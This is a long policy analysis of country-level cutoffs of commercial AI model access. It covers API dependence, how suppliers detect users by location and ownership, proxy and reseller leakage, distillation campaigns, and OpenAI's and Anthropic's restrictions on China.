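# Country-Level Cutoffs of Commercial AI Models and the Security of Metered Access

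## What metered access is and who can end it

Metered access means using an AI model as a service. The customer pays for the amount used, and the model stays on the supplier's servers. Nearly every country outside the United States and China gets the most capable current models, called frontier models, this way. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, put the two countries' share of the computing power behind such models at about ninety per cent, and all fifty top-ranked models come from one or the other.

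The customer's software reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), which carries requests to the model and returns its answers. A cutoff here means ending that access for a whole country, nationality or ownership group, rather than closing the account of one misbehaving customer. Suppliers have imposed such cutoffs several times since 2024. The American company OpenAI blocked API traffic from China in 2024, its competitor Anthropic shut out Chinese-controlled firms in 2025, and in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide in response to a US government order against their foreign use.

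### The path of one request

GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot in the British government's mobile app, is a good example because the ministry behind it has published how it works in unusual detail. The Government Digital Service's October 2025 transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*, covers every step.

Suppose someone asks the app how to apply for a tax reference number. The question goes first to the ministry's own software, which runs on rented Amazon servers. The software scans the text for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds any. Otherwise it saves the question in an encrypted database and searches an index of government guidance for the passages closest in meaning. The index covers roughly 100,000 pages, split into some 700,000 passages. Even this search depends on a rented model, Amazon's Titan, which turns text into numbers so that a computer can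 compare meanings.

The ministry's software then sends the question and the matching passages over an encrypted connection to Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) resells other companies' models. There, Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, writes an answer, which Bedrock sends back. One question can require several such calls, because the ministry also uses language models to sort incoming questions and check finished answers. The user receives a few paragraphs with links to the official pages they are based on.

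Each call to a model carries a credential. OpenAI, for example, tells developers to create an API key and have their software send it with every request over HTTP. In its simplest form, a cutoff happens when the supplier stops accepting the key, so the software no longer gets answers from the model.

After each exchange, the ministry keeps the question, the answer and details of the model's responses for twelve months. It also has the software around the model, the index, and a set of test questions for grading the answers. It does not train the model and never receives a copy of it, even though the record describes a "private instance" of Claude inside the government's own AWS account. The word "private" refers to the data. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Amazon runs each developer's models in a dedicated deployment account that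 the developer cannot enter, so Anthropic does not see the citizens' questions.

Holding a model means having its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy, and that the weights never leave the supplier's servers when the service is sold over an API. A ministry with its own copy could keep using the model after disconnecting from the developer, and nobody could recall the file.

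Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, makes the same distinction in terms of trade law: access to a capability crosses the border, but possession of the technology does not. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on an open search system, treats the ability to operate without an outside provider's continued cooperation as one aspect of sovereignty. By that test, the British ministry controls all of its chatbot except the model that generates the answers.

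### Who can stop the answers

Four parties can end the service:

- The provider can change its terms or stop accepting a customer's requests, as OpenAI did with traffic from China.
- The provider's government can order the provider to stop, as the US government did in June 2026.
- A cloud company that resells the model can drop the model or the customer, whatever the developer would prefer.
- The user's own government can forbid people and firms under its authority to use a model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports from July 2026 that the United States was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, the kind whose developers publish the weights.

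When the user is part of the state, a ban by its own government is the state's choice and hardly a threat, so only the other three parties matter for a state's dependence on foreign AI.

Buying a model through a reseller adds a party who can end the service, and the developer and its government can still end it too. Bedrock runs models in accounts that their developers cannot enter, but this did not keep resold models available in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski report that customers of the large cloud platforms lost the two models at the same time as everyone else, because the duty to comply lay on Anthropic and not on the platforms. GitHub (2026), which offers Anthropic's models in its Copilot programming assistant, suspended one of them, Fable 5, three days after announcing its arrival.

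Access through a cloud provider can make a model easier to replace. In an answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025), Baroness Lloyd of Effra said that GOV.UK Chat reached Anthropic's models through an existing agreement with AWS, which let the team test models from several suppliers. The chatbot still ran on AWS's Bedrock service as of February 2026, according to its maintenance page, *Support GOV.UK Chat*.

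A fifth party, a government that is neither the supplier's nor the user's, sometimes sets off a suspension. In July 2025 the American company Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, a Russia-backed oil refiner in India, after new European Union sanctions covered the refiner. Microsoft restored the services days later (Hydrocarbon Processing, *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy*, 2025). The suspension affected cloud services rather than AI models, but a model that runs in the cloud is open to the same kind of pressure. Lawfare called the episode an awkward precedent for the EU, which had vocally opposed the power it used.

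### What "revocable" means

Access is revocable if the supplier, or a government with power over the supplier, can end it without the user's consent. "Supplier" here covers both the developer and the reseller. A technical outage does not count as revocation, because nobody decides to cause it. A price rise or a narrower list of permitted uses does not count either, though *Project Greenhouse* includes both among the risks of relying on an outside provider, and a steep enough price rise would feel much like losing access to the customer.

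A contract can make ending the service expensive or unlawful, but the supplier can still end it. By this definition all metered access is revocable, since someone other than the user always controls the servers. Knowing that access is revocable therefore tells a state rather little about its position. Whether access can be ended tends to be confused with whether anyone may lawfully end it and how likely anyone is to do so. Fortune (2026) described the June 2026 shutdown as Washington's first use of what some had dubbed a "kill switch". The phrase is accurate about the ability to end access, but it doesn't address whether doing so is lawful or likely.

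The ability to end access is a technical and organisational matter, and metered access can be ended, usually within hours. In June 2026 the US government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and both models were unavailable by the end of that day.

Whether a cutoff is lawful depends on statutes, sanctions rules and contracts, and the question may not be settled until long after the service has stopped. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework behind the June order plausible on its face, but finds it far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an "export". American export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use software running on American machines. This doubt did not delay the shutdown. For users, legality mostly determines whether they can get compensation or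 regain access, and Woodward and Rogoyski observe that such a withdrawal usually leaves the customer with no contractual remedy.

How likely anyone is to end access depends on their motives, and the evidence on this question is the weakest. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes alignment with one superpower as a bet that it will stay "willing and able" to provide access over the long term. American AI companies earn a growing amount of revenue from abroad, which gives them a financial reason not to withdraw access. Woodward and Rogoyski make this point and add that the June order overrode that incentive.

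Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that Washington acted for reasons of domestic cybersecurity, used export controls because they were the strongest tool available, and did not seriously consider the effect on allies. He was inferring motives within days of the event, so the claim needs some caution. If he is right, good relations with the supplier's government protect a country against a deliberate cutoff but do much less against an incidental one.

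States sometimes build alternatives to a foreign service before they know how likely a cutoff is. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, a longtime ally, still paid for its own satellite system, Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski take this as proof that the possibility of denial is enough to drive even allies to build alternatives. Europe also had industrial reasons for Galileo, so the case is not a clean test. But the US ability to cut off access clearly influenced the decision, at a time when few Europeans can have expected the United States to use it.

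### Comparing one cutoff with another

Cutoffs vary considerably in how much harm they do, and they can be compared on five facts: how much notice users had, the cutoff's scope, what remained available, how long it lasted, and who decided on it.

Notice is the time between when users learn of a cutoff and when the service stops. It has to be measured from when users learn, rather than when the provider does, because a provider may argue with its government for days while its customers know nothing.

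Scope means who lost access and to which models. It can differ greatly from what a government ordered. The June 2026 order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to tell them from Americans, so it closed the two models to everyone.

After a cutoff, a user may still have access to the same provider's older models, competitors' models, or any model whose weights the user already has. The user's fallback is the best substitute among these. On the day of the shutdown, GitHub listed Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 as unaffected. The order also did not cover Claude Sonnet 4, which GOV.UK Chat used according to its 2025 record. A government that depends entirely on a foreign provider can therefore be unaffected by a cutoff if it was not using the newest model.

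A cutoff's duration is the time from when service stops until it returns. A cutoff often has more than one end date, because a government may readmit some users before others.

The decision to cut off access may be split between one party that issues an order and another that chooses how to carry it out. The EU wrote the sanctions that covered Nayara, and Microsoft suspended the service and then restored it. Who decided may be the most useful of the five facts for a user planning ahead, because it identifies the party to bargain with.

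### The single project and the outsider state

In all these cases the user could in principle switch to another supplier. GOV.UK Chat had done so before any cutoff. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports that the system began on the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Claude. Having changed suppliers once, the government has some answer to losing one. The app had 563,000 registered users by the time the chatbot opened to everyone who signed in to the app.

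That answer would not be available under a single project, a hypothetical sole developer of the most advanced AI, national or multinational, with no rival near its level. An outsider state is one that has no control over the single project and depends on it for access. Which states were outsiders would depend on who ran the project. If it were purely American, Britain would be an outsider, and so would China if it came to rely on the service.

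The nearest current term to "outsider state" is Woodward and Rogoyski's "dependent states", which covers every country except the United States and China, to varying degrees. Dependent states today can choose between two producing countries and among several competing American companies, and they can download the weights of Chinese models. An outsider state would have only one source of the most advanced AI and would otherwise have to fall back on whatever lesser systems it could run or rent. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that a country reliant on foreign models and cloud platforms may keep its formal sovereignty but lose practical control over systems central to its defence, health care and industry. That warning concerns a world with competing suppliers, and a state with only one could not even threaten to take its business elsewhere.

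The commercial cutoffs are only a partial guide to how secure an outsider state's access would be. The suppliers in those cases were companies that wanted customers, and most of the users had alternatives. An outsider state could count on neither. But however many suppliers there are, a supplier can act quickly and the user has no technical means to resist, because the model runs on computers the supplier controls.

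## How a country's users are blocked and what still gets through

A supplier can shut out one customer by closing an account, but to shut out a country it first has to work out which of its customers belong to that country. With each API request, the supplier receives only a key, some text and the internet address of the machine that sent it, and none of these settles the question. Anything else it knows about the customer comes from sign-up or a later check, such as a phone number, a payment card, or perhaps a passport or company registration number.

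Whether someone may use Claude depends on their employer as well as their location. According to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), Anthropic excludes people physically in an unsupported region, meaning a country or territory that its terms leave out, such as China or Russia. It also excludes companies registered in such a region, together with their employees anywhere in the world, and companies in which people or organisations from such a region hold a controlling stake. A Russian engineer in Lisbon may use Claude if she works for a Portuguese company but not if she works remotely for a Moscow one, even though her internet address is the same in both cases.

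### Internet address, phone number and payment card

The internet address is the easiest thing to check, because every request arrives with one and a supplier can look up its country in a database. The address gives the location of the last machine that handled the request. When a person uses a chatbot at home, that is usually the person's own country. When a company's software passes the request on, it is the country of the company's server. For example, the model's supplier could not tell from the address on a GOV.UK Chat request whether the citizen was in Leeds or on holiday in Shenzhen.

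In June 2024 OpenAI e-mailed developers that its data showed API traffic from unsupported regions in their accounts, and that from 9 July it would take further measures to stop such traffic. Some recipients replied publicly that they had never worked from an unsupported region, and unwire.hk (2024), a Hong Kong technology site, collected several of their posts. One man used the API from a server in the United States and from his own computer in Dnipro, Ukraine, both supported countries. When he wrote to OpenAI, an automated reply apologised that his region was not supported. Another developer used the API only for himself and pointed out that Spain and Switzerland were supported. He asked which of his keys was responsible and where the traffic had come from.

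The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes one case that was partly explained. A developer with several keys for different projects tried to comply by blocking traffic from unsupported regions, but couldn't tell which key was responsible. After repeated enquiries, OpenAI's support team indicated that the traffic came from China or Hong Kong. The trigger appears to have been an app on Cloudflare Workers, which accounted for about 5% of the traffic. Cloudflare runs such small programs on its own machines in many countries, usually close to where the request comes from.

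Either someone in Hong Kong was using the developer's app without the developer's knowledge, and OpenAI had found the kind of traffic it was looking for, or Cloudflare relayed a permitted user's request through a machine in Hong Kong, and the warning was a mistake. The address looks the same in both cases. All these accounts come from the developers, so they show that the test confused people who believed they were complying, but the error rate can't be estimated from them. The developers did have about two weeks to object.

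The test also misses people in unsupported regions whose traffic passes through a relay in a supported one, because they appear to be in the supported region. Suppliers look for such relays too. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) mentions reports from early October 2026 that Anthropic had blocked users in Russia and elsewhere who were connecting this way.

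A phone number is even weaker evidence of location. Anthropic sends verification codes only to numbers from supported locations. The country code shows where a phone company issued the number, so the check can turn away an emigrant who has kept a number from home and let through someone in an excluded country who has a number from a supported one. A check at sign-up also doesn't show who uses the account a year later.

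Payment cards are harder to obtain across borders because a bank has normally identified the holder. Anthropic requires the billing address to match the card's country of origin, and that country must be a supported billing location. A person who lives in one country and banks in another can fail this check for reasons unrelated to the regional rule. The larger gap is that a card identifies only the payer, so an overseas subsidiary or a reseller with a valid card passes regardless of who uses the model.

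### Passports and nationality

Anthropic added a stricter check in April 2026, when it began asking some users for identity documents. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the user shows a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card to an outside firm, Persona, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone who verifies on behalf of an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. The check can wrongly stop legitimate users who submit a blurry photograph, an expired document or a mistyped registration number, though they can try again.

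More serious complaints came in October 2026 from Russians living abroad. Meduza describes a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, a supported country, who used a paid account for work. Anthropic closed the account as soon as he uploaded his Russian passport, two days after charging him for his subscription. Users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia reported much the same. Another user could only export his old conversations, and his appeal failed. Yet Anthropic's regional policy does not restrict access by nationality or citizenship.

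The evidence doesn't quite show that Anthropic was applying an unannounced nationality test. The user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic's security team told him that automated systems had found many "signals" of a violation and that staff had reviewed them. His passport may have been only the last of these signals. Anthropic also doesn't choose at random whom to ask for documents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) notes that a check can follow unauthorised resale or access from an unsupported region.

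Chinese passport holders had mixed results, which also counts against a simple nationality rule. Some kept their accounts after the check. One passed on 31 October but lost the account after a second review on 12 November. By that date Anthropic had not published the number of checks or closures, and it had not commented on the Russian complaints when Meduza reported them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often the process goes wrong, but a customer in a permitted country can lose a working account without learning why.

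Users in blocked countries sometimes lose their accounts for absurd reasons unrelated to the regional rule. TMTPost's *Claude封号简史* ("A short history of Claude account bans") describes a Chinese user who knew that mainland China was outside the service area and had expected for over a year to lose his account. Anthropic finally closed it, saying he appeared to be under 18.

Checking a passport is a good way to confirm someone's identity, but it doesn't reliably show where they live. A residence permit would be better evidence of that, though recent emigrants often lack one. A passport check also reveals little about the person's employer, and it can't stop a verified user from passing the account to someone else.

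A real nationality test would pass an American in Shanghai and fail a Russian in Auckland, the reverse of Anthropic's regional policy, which goes by location. It would also require documents from everyone, including the supplier's compatriots, because there is no other way to tell who is foreign. Testing nationality is harder still for an API, because the supplier deals with a company and not with the people who use that company's software. This difficulty led to the worldwide shutdown of June 2026. Even with perfect documents, the test would miss some of the people a government might worry about, such as a citizen working for a foreign state, and would block many foreign residents who pose no risk.

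### Who owns the customer

A Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt can pass location and payment checks because it has a German internet address, a German bank card and possibly an entirely German staff. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) added an ownership test, which excludes organisations whose ownership puts them under control from an unsupported jurisdiction, wherever they operate. This includes entities more than 50% owned, "directly or indirectly", by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reported that the ban also covers customers who reach the models through cloud services.

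"Indirectly" can be counted in more than one way. Suppose a Chinese parent owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, and the holding company owns 60% of a German manufacturer. Multiplying the stakes gives the parent's economic share of the manufacturer:

0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36

The parent's 36% economic stake in the German firm is well below the line, but measured by votes, the firm is Chinese-controlled. The parent can outvote all the other shareholders of the Singapore company, so it decides how that company votes its 60% stake in the German firm, which is enough to outvote everyone else there.

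Anthropic's wording supports the second reading. The general test is control, and the word "includes" makes the 50% figure one instance of it, so a firm at 36% cannot assume it is exempt from the block. Meduza's paraphrase of the current rules also supports this reading, since it refers to a controlling stake held directly or indirectly. But the 2025 announcement gives no method for calculating indirect stakes, so the German manufacturer's lawyers would have to ask whether the company is also "more than 50% owned".

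The two methods can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose the Chinese parent owns 49% of the Singapore company and a local family owns the other 51%. The Singapore company owns 90% of the German firm, and the parent owns the remaining 10% directly. Multiplication then puts the parent's stake in the German firm at 0.49 × 0.90 + 0.10, or about 54%, which is above the 50% threshold. But the family controls the Singapore company and, through it, the German firm. Read literally, the 50% clause could therefore exclude a company that no Chinese shareholder controls.

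Longer ownership chains widen the gap between economic share and control. If each company owns 60% of the next, the parent's economic share falls below 8% after five steps, but its control is as firm as after one. A 40% owner may also control a firm in practice if the other shareholders are small and passive. A test based on control covers that case in principle, but someone has to judge whether the owner has control.

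To apply the ownership test, the supplier needs to know who owns the customer. The registration number that Anthropic requests leads to the German company. Finding the Singapore holding company takes another search, and finding the Chinese parent takes one more. Company registers also vary in how much they reveal. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, cited reports that firms including Ant Group and ByteDance had reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services, and that Anthropic had increased its detection in response. So the test can miss even a large, well-known Chinese company.

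The ownership rule assumes that a government with power over a firm's owner can put pressure on the firm. Whom the rule wrongly blocks depends on whether one accepts that premise. Anthropic excludes the German manufacturer's engineers on this ground, even though they may have no dealings with China. A firm can also become ineligible without changing anything it does, as soon as a Chinese buyer acquires a majority of its shares.

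### How much gets through

Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, made an early attempt to measure use in excluded countries. The study is now dated because it covers the first months of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, when opening an account required an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country. They looked for traces of ChatGPT in the abstracts of scientific preprints, which are papers posted before journal review. They had ChatGPT polish abstracts written before it existed, then trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions. This was feasible because early ChatGPT overused certain words, the best known being "delve".

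By August 2023 the classifier flagged about 22% of preprints from China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, and about 11% of those from countries with legal access. The gap appeared before Baidu's Ernie Bot, the first major Chinese alternative, opened to the general public at the end of that month. In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, use did not differ significantly between countries with and without legal access. The gap then grew to about 8 percentage points in biology and medicine and 2 points in a sample drawn mostly from physics, mathematics and computing, after adjusting for field and month.

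Chinese scientists may have had more reason to want help with English, so their use might have been higher still without the restriction. Bao and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still about 2 points higher where OpenAI prohibited it. The comparison helps, but it assumes that demand in, say, South Korea was similar to demand in China, which nobody measured. The classifier also infers use from wording, so some of the use it detected in the later months may have been of other models. The results justify the conclusion that the restriction did not keep use low among scientists, but they can't show that it had no effect. They also concern a task, polishing an abstract, that takes only a few minutes of access.

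OpenAI tightened its API block in July 2024, after the study period. More recent evidence comes largely from Anthropic and concerns organised use. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic linked about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to three Chinese laboratories. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

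According to Anthropic, the laboratories bought access from commercial proxy services, which spread traffic over large numbers of accounts and replace any that a supplier closes. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses, request metadata and signs of coordination such as shared payment methods. The location and payment tests therefore worked better for detecting coordination across thousands of accounts than for blocking individual ones.

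The practice continued after these findings were published. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports on a letter Anthropic sent to two US senators on 10 June 2026. In it, Anthropic attributed a further 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba, who it said had used almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is roughly 640,000 exchanges a day. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

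These figures are Anthropic's own and concern its competitors, and the company was arguing for tighter export controls when it published the first set. However, the counts are specific, and Anthropic has access to records that nobody else can see. The figures cover only the campaigns it detected, not ordinary users in China.

TMTPost reports that, according to Anthropic's share prospectus, 5–7% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found in breach of its policies or terms. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is between $1.65 billion and $2.3 billion. This gives only a rough sense of scale, because some of those customers will have broken rules unrelated to region, and the figure leaves out everyone Anthropic has not caught.

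In one office building in Beijing's Haidian district, six of about thirty tenants were selling Chinese customers access to Claude and similar services, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Suppliers have begun to act against the middlemen as well as the users. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reported that OpenAI was due to start screening third-party services on 20 November 2026 if they offer direct access to its models.

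### What the resellers deliver

A customer who pays an unofficial reseller cannot directly see which model answers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated this problem in what they call shadow APIs. These services sell access to well-known models under the reseller's own credentials, ignore regional restrictions and do not document where the answers come from.

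They found the resellers through published research. Among papers accepted at two major AI conferences in 2024, they located 2,113 with public code and identified 92 projects that called language models over an API. Twenty-one of these sent their requests to a shadow API. The team then searched GitHub for other code that used the same web addresses, added any new resellers, and repeated the search until it found no more. This produced 17 services, used in 187 papers. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of them. The method finds resellers popular with researchers who publish their code, and would probably miss the brokers in the Haidian office building.

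The researchers chose three services to audit more closely, selecting them for their popularity, public accessibility and range of models. They tested eight models on each, from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one service). To identify the model behind an endpoint, they used fingerprinting, which means sending a fixed set of questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. They also gave the resold and official versions the same exams and compared the scores.

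Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed the fingerprint test because their answers matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model only loosely. On two of the three services, endpoints sold as GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model that costs far less to run. The test was right 96% of the time in a trial where the researchers knew the true model.

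In four of the eleven failures, the answers matched a model from the same family that was larger or newer than the one requested. For example, a request for GPT-5-mini seemed to reach GPT-5. These customers got a better model than they had ordered, but they still did not know which model they were using.

The three services differed considerably in mathematics and science but much less in medicine and law, where all three did badly. The gaps below show how far the resold models fell short of the official ones on average, in percentage points.

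| Service | Endpoints matching a different model | Gap in mathematics and science | Gap in medicine and law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 8 | 9.81 | 16.96 |
| E | 2 of 8 | 2.64 | 15.71 |
| H | 4 of 8 | 6.46 | 14.75 |

Google's Gemini-2.5-flash accounted for most of the second gap. On multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing examination, it scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. The largest shortfall was 47.21 points, yet the model's fingerprint was correct on all three. Zhang and colleagues suspect, but could not confirm, that the resellers supplied the real model and limited the computation it could use for reasoning to save money. If they are right, a buyer could verify the model's identity and still receive a much poorer service. Price did not indicate quality either.

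The audit ran from September to December 2025, and its results apply only to those three services. It did not test any resold version of Claude. It does show that popular resellers, which researchers had relied on for their papers, could fail in ways an ordinary user would be unlikely to notice.

### Whether leakage helps a state

An unreliable channel can be well worth having for an individual who can check the output and tolerate interruptions. A programmer who loses an account can buy another, and a scientist who gets a clumsy paragraph can rewrite it.

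A ministry would have trouble relying on resellers. Four of the 17 that Zhang and colleagues studied shut down before the paper was finished, leaving customers with work in progress. A benefits office or a grid operator would have to expect the same, with no service agreement to enforce and usually no identifiable company to sue. It couldn't keep its requests private, because they pass through the reseller's machines on the way to the model. It also couldn't certify the system for safety, since the model might change from day to day. If a hospital service had tested the official Gemini-2.5-flash and then deployed a resold copy, it could have inferred almost nothing from the 84% test result about the model its doctors were using.

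Using the channel is also unlawful, or at least a breach of contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make the regional policy part of the agreement with every business customer, and official terms generally forbid the resale of keys. The supplier would therefore be entitled to cut off a public body that relied on such access. The public body would also find it difficult to hide its use, because a national service's traffic is large, regular and concentrated on a few tasks, much like the pattern Anthropic used to trace the laboratories.

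Some state uses don't need a dependable service. An intelligence agency might accept interruptions, and a laboratory that is distilling a model needs access only until it has collected enough answers. Leakage could matter most to a state in distillation, because the laboratory keeps the model it trained on those answers even after the supplier has closed every account. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

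It is unclear how much the Chinese models gained. Anthropic says their rapid progress depends in significant part on such extraction, but its post reports only the number of exchanges, not the resulting improvement. Anthropic also says that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips. China has the chips and laboratories to train its own model on millions of answers. A state with neither can only use the answers directly, and it gets no more of them once the account is closed.

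## Cutoffs chosen by providers: OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025

Before July 2024, developers in China who had managed to open an OpenAI account could often use the API, even though China had never been on the company's list of supported countries. OpenAI excluded mainland China and Hong Kong when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it blocked Chinese internet addresses from the ChatGPT website. But developers could call the API from those same addresses without a VPN (virtual private network) or any other relay, according to Lu, in *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*. The calls occasionally failed, which Lu took as a hint that OpenAI knew about them. It was unclear why the company let most of them through.

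Chinese regulators had also told technology companies, including Tencent and Ant Group, not to offer ChatGPT to the public, according to a February 2023 Nikkei Asia report that Lu cites. So Chinese startups were building products on a model that OpenAI did not offer in China and that regulators did not want there.

### OpenAI's two weeks' notice

Screenshots of OpenAI's warning e-mail spread on Chinese social media on 25 June 2024, two weeks before OpenAI was to begin blocking access on 9 July. Slashdot's *OpenAI To Pull Plug on 'Unsupported' Nations Like China From July 9* quotes the e-mail's only practical advice: "access the service in a supported region".

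Following that advice was expensive for some developers. One user wrote in *Identifying API Keys with Traffic from Unsupported Regions*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that they had already paid for hosting in Hong Kong until the end of 2025, and asked whether there was any solution. OpenAI's support staff told the developer with the Cloudflare app that the suspect traffic dated from before 2 June, so OpenAI was already sorting requests by place of origin at least three weeks before it warned anyone.

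OpenAI never properly explained why it acted when it did. A spokeswoman only repeated the substance of the e-mail, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024) called the motive unclear.

Reporters suggested several motives for the cutoff. Distillation is a better explanation than hacking or covert influence operations. Lu notes that the customers most affected included Chinese laboratories that trained their own models on OpenAI's answers, as well as developers of apps that run on ChatGPT. OpenAI later complained to Microsoft about distillation. It did not need to block whole countries to deal with hacking and influence operations, because it had already done so by closing particular accounts. In February 2024 it closed the accounts of five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea, and in May it announced that it had cut off at least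 five covert influence operations. OpenAI may also have expected Washington to impose a ban and wanted to act first. These explanations are all inferences, and the company may have had more than one motive.

The measure applied to every unsupported region, though China got most of the attention. The Batch's *OpenAI Blocks China, Tests for Human-Level Models, Music Industry Sues AI Startups* lists Cuba, Iran, Russia, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela among the other countries where OpenAI appeared to have been answering API calls despite not officially supporting access.

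### The Azure exception

On the day the screenshots spread, Microsoft used the Chinese platform WeChat to publish a step-by-step guide to moving work from OpenAI's API to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which sold the same models. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer at the time. Its local office said that its offerings in Hong Kong had not changed and that OpenAI, as an independent company, "makes its own decisions" (South China Morning Post's *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong*).

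Microsoft could do this because its partnership with OpenAI lets it set its own policy on selling the GPT models in China, as Ford and Hawkins explain in *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models*. It also had more reason to stay. According to the analyst Kevin Xu, whom Lu quotes, every region of Microsoft's business has an ambitious sales quota, so the Azure team saw OpenAI's exit as a chance to meet its own. OpenAI, a startup with no such quotas, could leave a market more easily.

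Under its agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft does not host the models in Chinese data centres, for fear of theft, so customers in China reach them over the internet in places such as Singapore. Because the two suppliers had different terms, a company in Beijing could use GPT models through Microsoft after 9 July, even though OpenAI would refuse its requests.

The route narrowed in October 2024, when Microsoft told individual developers in mainland China that their access would end on 21 October because "local regulatory requirements" allowed only business customers to subscribe. Developers received the notice on 17 October, four days before the cutoff, according to Yicai Global's *Microsoft to Stop Azure OpenAI Service for Individual Developers in China*. MLex's *Microsoft to terminate Azure OpenAI service for individual developers in China* (2024) reported that Microsoft had given customers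 seven days to adjust. Both periods were shorter than the one OpenAI had given. If Microsoft's explanation is accurate, Chinese rather than American rules closed this channel to individuals.

Sales to companies grew quickly. Judson Althoff, then Microsoft's chief commercial officer, told an internal sales meeting in July 2025 that Azure's AI revenue was growing faster in China than in any other sales territory. Revenue there had roughly tripled in the year to June 2025, after rising 400% the year before. By June 2026 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year with Microsoft on AI and cloud services. Ford and Hawkins add that much of the Chinese companies' spending supports their expansion abroad, so the figures are a poor measure of use inside China.

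OpenAI complained privately that Microsoft was doing too little to stop Chinese customers from distilling its models. Microsoft uses automated monitoring against distillation, but it does not watch its Chinese customers more closely than others. In November 2026, more than two years after OpenAI's block, Microsoft was still selling OpenAI's models to large Chinese companies, and ByteDance was in advanced talks to spend about $500 million more on Azure, mostly for those models. *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026) describes OpenAI as angered by the plan.

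A reseller does not usually offer this much protection, as customers of the cloud platforms found in June 2026. Azure's Chinese customers kept their access in 2024 because Microsoft had its own right to sell the models, wanted the business and was under no order to stop. If any one of these conditions had been missing, they would probably have lost access too.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic's restriction began with a similar list. On 4 September 2025, the company added the ownership test, which has a 50% threshold and took effect immediately. OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups* names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies the test could affect.

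Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic gave its reasons at length. It argued that laws can compel companies controlled by authoritarian states to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that these companies would find the pressure hard to resist wherever they operated and whatever their employees wanted. A foreign subsidiary could therefore build applications that eventually served a hostile military. It could also distil Anthropic's models, or use them to compete with "trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries.

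These are claims about what a subsidiary could do, and Anthropic cited no case of one doing it. Five months later, it published its account of distillation campaigns by three Chinese laboratories. That account supports the company's concern about distillation but gives less support to the argument about legal compulsion, since the laboratories were acting in their own commercial interest and Anthropic did not show that the Chinese state had told them to do anything. The last reason, about competition, is partly commercial, though Anthropic presented it as a matter of national interest.

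An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", a figure repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The estimate is Anthropic's own, and the company had an interest in showing that its principles were costly. Anthropic also understood that some of the business would go to rivals, according to *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* (Hughes, 2025). It could still afford the loss. That week it had announced $13 billion in new investment and more than 300,000 business customers.

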